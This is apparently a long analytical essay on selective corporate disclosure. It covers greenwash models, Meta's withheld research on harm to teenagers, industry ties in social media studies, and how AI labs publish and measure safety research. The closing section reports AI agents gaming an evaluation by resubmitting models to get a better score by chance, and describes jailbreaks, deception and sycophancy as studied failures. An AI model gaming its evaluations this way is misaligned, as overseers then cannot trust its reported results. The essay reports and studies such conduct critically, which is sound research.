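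The clean company here is not entirely innocent, since it would have hidden its failure if it could. In the model, a company that knows only of a success can safely report it, because the activist never accuses anyone wrongly. Real managers seem less confident. Lyon and Maxwell cite interviews in which many managers worried that outsiders would see any publicity for their good works as self-serving, and said they did little or nothing to promote them. They also note that activists at a 2002 summit denounced BP, which often talked about its efforts on global warming, while Exxon, one of the loudest sceptics, attracted less attention. A campaign against greenwash can therefore discourage companies with a decent record from reporting it.

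How well a company knows its own record makes a big difference. If the penalty is large enough to rule out greenwash, a company with mixed results stays silent only when the chance of success is above

1 ÷ (2 − θ),

where θ is the chance that it knows each result. With θ at 0.5, companies with more than a 67% chance of success stay silent. With θ at 0.9, only those above 91% do. As in Dye's model, silence protects a company less when outsiders are fairly sure that it has the information.

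Lyon and Maxwell conclude that governments should encourage environmental management systems, which are procedures for measuring and controlling a company's effect on the environment. Companies have a reason to resist these systems, because once everyone knows a company has one, its silence looks more suspicious. They cite a 2000 study in which many US companies avoided a well-known standard for such systems to limit public access to internal information. A company can gain from testing in secret but gains much less from tests that everyone knows about, so outsiders will probably have to insist on the latter.

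The model could also explain why Patten's results conflict with Clarkson's. Cleaner companies have more good news to publish, but they are more likely to say nothing when their results are mixed. Either cleaner or dirtier companies might therefore disclose more, depending on how hard activists are pushing. This is plausible, but hard to refute with either result because the model allows both. Lyon and Maxwell suggest measuring the pressure on each company as well as its pollution. They cite a 2009 study that did so, using the Carbon Disclosure Project, through which investors ask companies about their emissions. Companies in industries such as oil and electricity were more likely than other companies to answer when shareholders had filed resolutions against them.

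### Which facts companies leave out

More recent research looks at which facts companies disclose rather than how much they disclose. Researchers writing for the London School of Economics studied thousands of companies in 46 countries between 2005 and 2008 to see whether they published many unimportant figures while leaving out the most important ones. How much companies did this depended largely on scrutiny from campaigners and other outsiders, and on the spread of international transparency norms. Activists may therefore do some good even without the power to audit companies.

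*Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) examines how companies with poor environmental records, listed on US stock exchanges, decide what to reveal. It starts from a problem for simple accounts of greenwashing: companies publish negative environmental information as well as positive, and selective reports can backfire if people find them untruthful. The study explains the choice by financial materiality, meaning whether an issue affects a company's finances enough that investors would want to know about it. This usefully refines both theories, because an investor and a person living next to a factory want different facts. A report could include everything relevant to the share price and still omit a harm that costs the company nothing.

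The European Union tried to take much of this choice away from companies with its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which made detailed reports compulsory. In February 2025 it began to simplify the directive, and the changes have partly dismantled it. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, most of the companies that the original rules covered had not yet published a report under them.

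## Social media: withheld internal studies and undisclosed academic ties

Economists expect outsiders to treat a company's silence as bad news, but only if they know the company has results. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has studied harm to its users for years with no general duty to publish what it finds. The public has learned about these studies mainly through employee leaks and lawsuits, so most of the evidence comes from people in dispute with the company.

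### Haugen's documents and Project Mercury

In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, gave Congress internal documents that included research on how Instagram affected teenagers' mental health. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, complained that critics had used such disclosures "to construct a false narrative", according to *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025), testimony by a former Meta researcher.

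In 2020 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happens when people stop using Facebook. According to an internal document, people who quit for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison". School districts suing Meta allege that it then shut the research down (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025). A Meta spokesman replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed (The National, *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, 2025).

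The spokesman may be right, since people in such a study know they have quit and may report feeling better because they expect to. But Meta may also have used the flawed method as an excuse to drop an unwelcome study, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct without seeing the design. Meta was able to take part in a careful study of this kind, because it joined academics in a much larger one later that year.

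### Questions the company did not want answered

In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers alleged that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children, mostly in virtual reality (VR). Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represents them, says they filed their disclosures with Congress and two federal regulators. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee.

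Sattizahn said that after Haugen's disclosures, Meta assigned each researcher in a sensitive area a legal partner who had to approve plans, data and reports. In one of his first VR studies, 44% of headset users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, including 39% who reported rudeness and 14% who reported physical sexual advances. Sattizahn said Meta told him to describe the harm as industry-wide and later removed questions about psychological and emotional harm from his research because the answers were too "risky" to know. He also said his team found that children in Germany were receiving demands for sex acts and nude photos through Meta's headsets, and that the company ordered him to erase the evidence.

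Savage took charge of research on children's safety in VR in 2022, eight years after Meta bought the headset maker Oculus. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025), she told senators she could not say what percentage of children came to harm because Meta would not let her study it. Meta said in 2023 that it had no record of large numbers of under-age users. Savage said this was because it had deliberately avoided collecting the data. By her account, if Meta had acknowledged those children, US privacy law would have required it to remove them, and it would have had to report fewer users to its shareholders.

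A company may avoid researching a question if knowing the answer would create a duty, as in Matthews and Postlewaite's model. Avoiding the research also means there are no findings to leak.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta has said any deletions protected the privacy of minors. That could justify deleting a child's name or a recording of their voice, but it wouldn't explain dropping questions about emotional harm from a survey of adults. The testimony comes from former employees who want Congress to regulate Meta, so their accounts of its motives deserve some caution, but a court has given some support to their description of the lawyers' role.

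### Court rulings and the 2026 settlement

The District of Columbia is suing Meta over harm to teenagers' mental health. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold some documents in the case. She wrote that, to limit the company's liability, Meta's lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block", "button up" or "limit" their research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. She applied the crime-fraud exception, under which a client loses the privilege if it sought legal advice to further a crime or fraud. Meta disagreed and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

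Williams needed only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof of fraud. In January 2026, a federal judge in California decided that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users, as Field (2026) reported in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. The District's appeals court refused in July to overturn Williams's ruling because it found no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that had supported Meta's appeal. A court can find no such error without fully agreeing with the judge. The tobacco companies had also routed sensitive research through lawyers, and Sarokin objected to that practice on similar grounds in 1992.

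On 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a federal trial in California, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the cost at up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of which depends on whether competitors accept similar terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to restrict teenagers' use at night, hide the number of likes on their posts by default and let them switch off personalised feeds.

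The settlement does not end claims by individuals and school districts. In October, Meta settled with a teenager during another trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

The lawsuits also produced figures on how many people used Meta's existing safety tools. Some tools had adoption rates below 2%, and parental supervision covered less than 1% of young US users, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy. Savage had accused Meta of advertising safety features it knew were largely unused. The figures fit the gap Bromley and Powell describe between means and ends, since a company can build every tool it promised and still protect very few children.

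An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, said the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents would be unlikely to see the data. James Steyer, who runs the campaign group Common Sense Media, attributed the settlement partly to the "devastating evidence" emerging at the trial. If he is right and the new limits work, some of Meta's internal research will have reduced risk, but years late and through decisions made by the company's opponents.

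### What the company publishes

Meta has also published plenty of research, including reports that Facebook helps people through grief, encourages them to vote and is associated with longer life. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each finding may be true, but point out that a company that can approve or block its scientists' papers will tend to release the favorable ones.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues' best example is a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several hateful organisations' accounts at once. The bans came during the protests of 2020, when hate speech was peaking on all platforms, so it would probably have fallen without them. Facebook must have tried other remedies over the years, yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no paper by the company about one that failed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many attempts came before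 the reported success.

The choice of what to measure can have a similar effect. Researchers at Twitter, now X, tested whether notes written by users reduced the spread of misleading posts. They counted sharing only after a note appeared, when most of it had already happened. The notes looked effective by that measure, but would have looked much less effective if the researchers had counted all sharing.

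### One vote result under two rules

Whether a result counts as an effect can also depend on the statistical threshold researchers choose. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the example of a 2020 experiment that Meta ran with academics, which Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. It included 19,857 Facebook users. The researchers paid about a quarter of them $150 to stay off Facebook for the six weeks before the US presidential election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week.

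Each participant was then given a score of 1 for voting for Donald Trump, −1 for voting for Joe Biden and 0 for anything else. Staying off Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, which is equivalent to 1.3% of Trump's voters switching to Biden or 2.6% of them not voting. The p-value was 0.015, meaning that if Facebook made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 1.5% of the time.

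The experiment had eight main outcomes on each of two platforms, Facebook and Instagram, which makes 16 tests. If neither platform affected anything, chance would be expected to produce

16 × 0.015 = 0.24

results with a p-value this low. The researchers found three, so a rough estimate of the share that are false alarms is 0.24 ÷ 3, or 8%. The paper's slightly different method gives 0.076, which statisticians call the q-value. Before the data came in, the researchers had committed to calling a result significant only if its q-value was below 0.05.

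| Where Meta's researchers used the rule | Rule | Value for the vote result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2010 study of benefits to well-being | p below 0.10 | 0.015 | An effect |
| Studies of benefits to voter turnout | p below 0.05 | 0.015 | An effect |
| The 2020 election experiment | q below 0.05 | 0.076 | No significant effect |

The example shows that the choice of rule can change the headline, but it is weak evidence that Meta chose the rule for that purpose. Some correction was sensible, since a study with 16 tests is likely to find something by chance. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. The paper's abstract mentions that leaving Facebook may have reduced Trump's vote, and Gentzkow called the effect "not tiny" at a seminar, according to Nieman Lab (2024). The 2010 study also had different authors.

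If papers on benefits use a looser rule for significance than papers on harms, a legislator who counts "significant" results will find benefits more easily than harms. Applying one rule to both would fix this, though some of the benefits might then no longer count as significant either.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues' second objection applies to any experiment that asks people to take a break. Polarisation or depression may build up over years of use, so a few weeks away might not reverse it. A person who quits also still lives among people who use Facebook, and may be affected by their use. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge both limits. However, Project Mercury apparently detected a change after only one week, so such experiments can sometimes find harm.

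### Company ties in leading journals

Company money and data can also influence the academics who study social media, partly through industrial selection. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examines how common ties to companies are, using 295 articles that 1,210 authors published in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals.

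An author counted as having a tie if Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had employed or funded them, or if they had done research with an employee of one of those companies. The tie had to fall within the journal's disclosure period for competing interests, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. Money from one company counted even if the article was about another company's platform. The researchers used public records and checked every funding and employment tie by hand against a second source.

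| Type of tie | Share of the 295 articles |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| Declared as a competing interest | 13% |
| Identifiable anywhere in the article | 20% |
| Any tie, including those found in public records | 49% |

Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. The authors were not necessarily hiding it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) mention scientists who thanked a company for funding and declared no competing interests in the same article, which suggests that those scientists did not consider the money relevant.

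Only 21% of the authors had a tie, but an article counts as having one if any of its authors does. The ties were unevenly spread. The study gave each scientist one point for each year of funding from, or collaboration with, each company, so three years with two companies made six points. The average score was 1.27 and the highest was 33. The top tenth of authors held 79% of the points. Scientists who co-wrote six or more of the articles almost always had a tie, which makes it hard for editors to find an experienced expert without one.

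The study also identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the articles, and 34% of these editors had a tie to one of the four companies. None of the published articles disclosed an editor's tie. The study found that editors with ties had handled several papers by their own recent co-authors, but it found no such cases among the other editors.

These counts probably miss a lot of company funding. When the researchers compared the editors' CVs with public records, the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. But much of the missing money may have gone to people already counted as having ties, so the share of articles affected could be only a little higher than 49%.

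### How the study reached 80%

According to the 2026 study, about 80% of the articles had a tie to a company in their writing or review. This figure is partly an estimate, because journals rarely name their reviewers.

The researchers knew of a tie through an author or editor for 194 of the 295 articles. For the other 101, they assumed two anonymous reviewers each. They took the chance that a reviewer had a tie from the 82 reviewers whose names journals had published, of whom 29.9% did. By simple arithmetic, the chance that at least one of two reviewers has a tie is

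1 − (1 − 0.299)² ≈ 51%.

That would add about 51 articles, for a total of 245, or 83%. The study's figure is slightly lower, at 79.9% (range 74% to 85%).

The result does not depend heavily on the reviewers, though 82 is a small sample and those who agree to be named may differ from those who don't. If anonymous reviewers were only half as likely as named ones to have a tie, the simple calculation would still give about 75%, and without any reviewers the figure is 66%. The definition of a tie matters more, because a reviewer who wrote one paper with a Microsoft employee three years ago counts the same as one whose laboratory depends on Meta.

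### What the ties can and cannot tell a reader

The study sorted the articles into five topics by the sources they cited. Articles with ties were more common than expected in research on how people share misinformation, much of which tests how users respond to false headlines. They were scarce in research on how platforms work as systems. This pattern is consistent with distraction research because it directs attention to what users do and away from what companies build. But the share of articles with ties was about normal in mental health research, the area where Meta has faced its most expensive lawsuits.

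Bak-Coleman and colleagues say their data cannot show whether this tilt comes from industrial selection or from companies changing what scientists study. Scientists who study user behaviour may also need more help from companies.

None of this proves that any particular paper is biased. The study compared topics but, unlike Barnes and Bero's work on passive smoking, did not check whether articles with ties reached more favourable conclusions. Two of the researchers had accepted accommodation from Google or Meta at conferences, and their research centre has received money from Microsoft, yet hardly anyone would call the paper friendly to technology companies. It is reasonable to check an article's comparison, measures and thresholds because of a tie, but not to reject its results. Readers can't check how the team classified individual scientists, because it withheld its data to avoid identifying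 people.

### Independence can cost access

The strongest reason for academics to work with these companies is that only the companies have the data. Outsiders can collect public posts, but they usually can't see what appeared in each user's feed or change how the feed works. For the 2020 experiment, Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, deactivated participants' accounts and measured how long they spent on the platform. Scientists could not have done most of this without Meta's cooperation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that collaboration provides otherwise unavailable data and helps academic ideas reach products, and they do not want to ban it.

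One concern is that companies set the terms of researchers' access to data. Most platforms have restricted the data tools they once offered to researchers. X told some academics to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Even researchers with access usually have to delete their copies of any post that the platform has removed, so they will underestimate how much harmful material users saw.

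Data from a company can also be wrong. Academics in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for a dataset. They had produced several papers before it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate, but the academics had no other source to check the data against.

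A company can also change the product during a study. During the 2020 collaboration, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the academics' papers did not mention when first published. The measures may have been sensible precautions before an election, but they meant that some of the research tested a version of Facebook with less harmful content than usual. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

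A more recent project with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, gives four laboratories data on teenage users. The laboratories have agreed to publish whatever they find, but they can't request the specific content that those teenagers saw. They therefore can't look for patterns like the one Meta found in its own research, where eating-disorder-related material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

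Bak-Coleman and colleagues would prefer independent boards to decide who gets data, with strong privacy protections. They see the European Union's Digital Services Act as a first step because it lays the groundwork for compulsory access. The 2026 settlement instead provides for a research foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, as Scientific American reported, and Meta intends to share data with it, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). The foundation could produce research that neither Meta nor outside academics would have done alone, provided that its scientists can request data Meta would rather not share.

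## What AI labs publish as safety research

Meta kept much of its research on teenagers to itself, but AI labs regularly publish papers about how their products could go wrong. The number of papers does not show that the labs are reducing risk, since Exxon published plenty of climate science without changing its business. More useful questions are which dangers the labs study, what their tests measure, and whether anyone has used the results to make a model safer.

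### What companies and universities study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Most came from OpenAlex, a public database of research, and the rest from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. With help from an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research and sorted those into eight topics.

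Many papers have authors at several institutions, so the study split the credit. A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Citations per paper | 78 | 22 |
| Share of papers on safety and reliability | 16% | 12% |
| Share of papers on high-risk uses and harms | 4% | 6% |

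Companies therefore gave a larger share of their research to safety than universities did. They concentrated on alignment and testing models, mostly before release, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues' main criticism is that companies "severely neglect" what happens once people are using a model. The last row of the table covers topics such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

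The universities hardly did better, and the figures for single topics make the gap look less worrying.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

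Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, and accuracy is something their customers also want. They devoted a smaller share to medicine, finance and misinformation, but only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research. Part of the gap in medicine and finance probably just reflects university researchers trying out language models in hospitals and banks.

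The last row is more troubling because none of those papers, from either group, covered addiction or relationships with chatbots, although the chatbot company Character.ai was already facing lawsuits over both. *Brainrot*, which maps the safety topics that companies and AI researchers covered between 2022 and 2025, also lists addiction among the overlooked risks.

The study found the high-risk papers by searching titles and abstracts for particular words, so it missed any that used different ones. It also left out system cards, the reports that labs issue with new models, which often contain safety test results. It did not collect papers from Meta's website or include the roughly 13,000 citations of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, so the companies' lead in citations is probably larger than the table shows.

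A count of papers also misses unpublished work, such as when a lab fixes a fault in its chatbot without reporting it. *Brainrot* found that discrimination and hate speech had been a main safety concern in generative AI from the start, so companies may still be working on bias even though they publish few papers about it. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps because the company wanted to keep findings from competitors.

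Who has the data matters more than the difference between 4% and 6%. Only the companies have detailed records of how people use their chatbots, and those records could also be used as evidence in a lawsuit. As with social media, if the companies do not publish research on harm to users, few others can do that research properly.

### Safety tests that measure general ability

Labs often report safety progress as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In 2024, Ren and colleagues tested whether these scores measured a model's safety or only its capabilities.

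They began with 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the scores on the same scale, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the set, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

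Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings match and −100% if one reverses the other. Benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

| What the safety benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
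|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Refusing harmful requests despite human-written tricks | HarmBench | −31% |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP | −86% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability, so a lab could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and present the result as safety progress. Ren and colleagues cite Google DeepMind, which reported results on one part of a bias test. That part mainly measures reading comprehension, and the test's creators had included it only for comparison.

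Measures of calibration show how this can happen by accident. A well-calibrated model is right about 60% of the time when it says it is 60% sure. Researchers often use the Brier score, on which lower is better. For a model that is equally confident in all its answers, the score is

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

A model with 60% confidence in its answers that is right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, while a model with 100% confidence that is right 90% of the time scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The overconfident model has the better (lower) score because it is more accurate. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that keeps only the first term.

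A property with a high correlation can still be important. A model that makes fewer factual errors may well cause fewer accidents. But the improvement would probably have come anyway as models grew, so safety researchers deserve little credit for it. Greater ability also brings new dangers, as the result for cyberattacks shows. Ren and colleagues say the causes of safetywashing include public relations, researchers' need for grants, and a habit of treating anything from a safety team as safety research. Their correlations show that safetywashing is easy, but they don't measure how often companies do it on purpose.

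These figures are dated because they describe models from 2024 and earlier, which are far weaker than today's. The correlations can also change. Some tests built to fool earlier models may once have measured something other than general ability, but by 2024 their scores correlated with it. Ren and colleagues therefore recommended rechecking benchmarks as models change.

Some later research avoids most of the problem by comparing a model only with itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) measured each model before and after about 30 minutes of extra training, which makes a large gain in general ability unlikely. Ren and colleagues had warned that researchers tend to abandon such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular, so readers still have to check each paper for them.

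### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety of their AI models, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%.

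| Promise | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Advance AI safety research | 12 |
| Share non-public information on risks with governments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |

Companies did best on marking AI-generated images and audio so that people can recognise them, averaging 92%. Many got those points by default because they made no image or audio models. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%.

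The 16 companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. The paper gives the average score as 17% in its summary and 23% in its results, because it gives Palantir, a data analysis company, zero in one place and full marks in the other. Either way, at least ten of the companies scored zero.

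The contrast between research and safety teams fits the idea of decoupling. Twelve companies could cite safety research, but only Google and Inflection showed that their safety teams had enough resources or authority. Both had built safety checks into their pre-launch process. OpenAI had the highest overall score but did not earn this point.

However, a zero means only that the scorers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security would score zero on it if it published nothing about it. The companies had promised to publish information for just one of the eight commitments, and a lab has good reason not to describe its security in detail. The scorers accept this, but point out that at least one company had met each requirement on model weights, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

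This is a fair reply for a company that wants the public to trust it, but the scores are still better evidence of what companies disclose than of how secure they are. The scores may also be too high for companies that publish a lot. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

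### How the labs write about safety

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied the language of 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability" and took 25 relevant results from each. They then used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts create or justify power.

On one reading, the labs present themselves in these documents as the natural guardians of AI. OpenAI wrote that to deal with advanced AI's effects on society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", which makes building powerful models a qualification for overseeing them. It also named a retired general and other former security officials its safety committee had consulted. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability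 law.

De and colleagues also found that the labs spread responsibility across users, governments and civil society, but rarely said who would face consequences if a model hurt someone. The labs compared their tests to radiation monitoring at nuclear plants and test flights for new aircraft. Inspectors with legal powers oversee those industries, while the labs had mostly written their own rules.

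A lab that took safety seriously would probably publish many of the same sentences as a cynical one. It would name its experts, admit that tests can't predict everything and ask governments for help. De and colleagues' method therefore can't easily distinguish the two. For example, Google wrote that some uses of AI could change society so much that leaving the rules to companies would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues took this as a further claim to authority, because Google presented outside control as the exception. If inviting oversight and resisting it both count as claims to authority, it is hard to see what company statement could count against the theory.

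They also did not study readers. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a similar analysis of two essays, says that its claims are not about whether the essays persuade audiences. Legitimacy depends on what outsiders think, so measuring it would require asking them. De and colleagues' point about accountability is more useful, because anyone can check whether a document says who must act, by when, and what happens if they don't.

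### Talk of distant risks

Some critics think the labs' choice of which dangers to emphasise is a business strategy. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, contrasts the labs with tobacco companies. Tobacco companies asked for more research whenever evidence of harm appeared, while AI executives warn that their products could one day destroy civilisation. Kayser-Bril argues that these warnings make current problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and suggest that only the labs can handle the technology.

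*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* similarly describes OpenAI's executives as emphasising catastrophes while deflecting attention from nearer problems such as job losses. This differs from the tobacco companies' distraction research because the danger the executives emphasise comes from their own company's product.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public warning about extinction. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning's words and praised the voluntary rules that companies had agreed to in the United States. Within months, she was pushing to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

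But leading AI scientists signed the same warning, and politicians may have listened to them. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned the strategy together and cites no internal memo like the ones that exposed the tobacco companies. The strategy would also be risky, since a company that tells people its product might kill them invites strict regulation. Kayser-Bril acknowledges that the nuclear industry, by contrast, always played down the risk of catastrophe.

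*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's current harms. Its three experiments included 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its current harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about current harms. Every group thought current harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

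One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of current harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, people who read such headlines rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

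Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make the public forget about bias or misinformation. They don't show how years of such warnings affect a lawmaker with time for only one AI bill, or a lab deciding which research to fund. Kayser-Bril's argument is mainly about politicians, so it could still be right, but there is little evidence for it.

### Does lab safety work mainly buy goodwill?

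Some people who do worry about catastrophic risks argue on online forums that the labs' safety teams raise perceived safety more than actual safety. They say the labs can use the teams' work to attract idealistic engineers and head off stricter rules, while the researchers struggle to keep up with ever more powerful models. Some of these critics describe such jobs as close to ceremonial, much as Meyer and Rowan described safety departments in the 1970s.

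Safety research leaves the public worse off only if the extra trust it creates does more harm than the research prevents. For example, if the research cuts the harm from each use of a model by 10%, total harm rises only when the extra trust increases use by more than about 11%. The critics don't estimate either number. Trust could also do harm that this calculation leaves out, such as by delaying a law.

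A researcher at one lab replied that work on extinction risk is an inefficient way to gain goodwill. Most people find the subject strange, so a company that only wanted a better image could improve it more easily by working on something with wider appeal, such as sharing the benefits of AI. This is a good argument about the general public, but another forum user pointed out that the people who take extinction risk seriously include some influential figures and many talented engineers, whom the labs want to recruit. The researcher's argument also implies that outsiders should be more suspicious of popular kinds of safety work, which earn goodwill more easily.

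Defenders of lab safety jobs add that employees can see what the labs are doing, influence colleagues informally and report reckless behaviour. Critics ask when any of them would do so. Both sides would learn more from how labs have treated unwelcome findings before a release than from job descriptions.

Even effective research could have a bad result if labs can choose whether to adopt it. The argument is that careful labs add each new safeguard and slow down, while reckless ones skip it and pull ahead, leaving a less careful lab in the lead. Its proponents want governments to require the same safeguards of everyone. The weakest premise is that safeguards slow a lab down much, since some turn out to slow it very little.

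### Research that changed how models behave

Outsiders have adopted some of the labs' safety research on a large scale. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop a way to train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Meta later used more than 1.4 million such comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat, and Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, used about 300,000 pairs of answers, according to Chen and colleagues.

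The technique changed the design of many products, so it meets part of the decision-change criterion. Its effect on risk is less clear. Strauss and colleagues note that it also made chatbots more useful and helped bring OpenAI and Anthropic to prominence. They count sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, among the side effects that alignment researchers overlooked.

Chen and colleagues' own study, from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, provides more direct evidence. It covers ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's rules). For each failure, five AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to fix it in a small open model. The agents read earlier research, proposed and tested training methods, and shared their results.

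The study scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score it closed. A model that improves from 60% to 70% closes

(70 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60) = 25%

of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the study combined them with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%. This rewards methods that change the behaviour in general.

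The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The study also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, because an agent could otherwise make a model safer by making it useless.

For all ten failures, the top method improved on the original model's score on another benchmark that the agents had no information about. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and reduced almost all the failures in simulated conversations designed to provoke them.

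Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the AI, because the humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The winning AI method was also the best of about 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. Cost may matter more to a lab, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

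Chen and colleagues found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a better score by chance. None of the best methods reported in the study came from those attempts.

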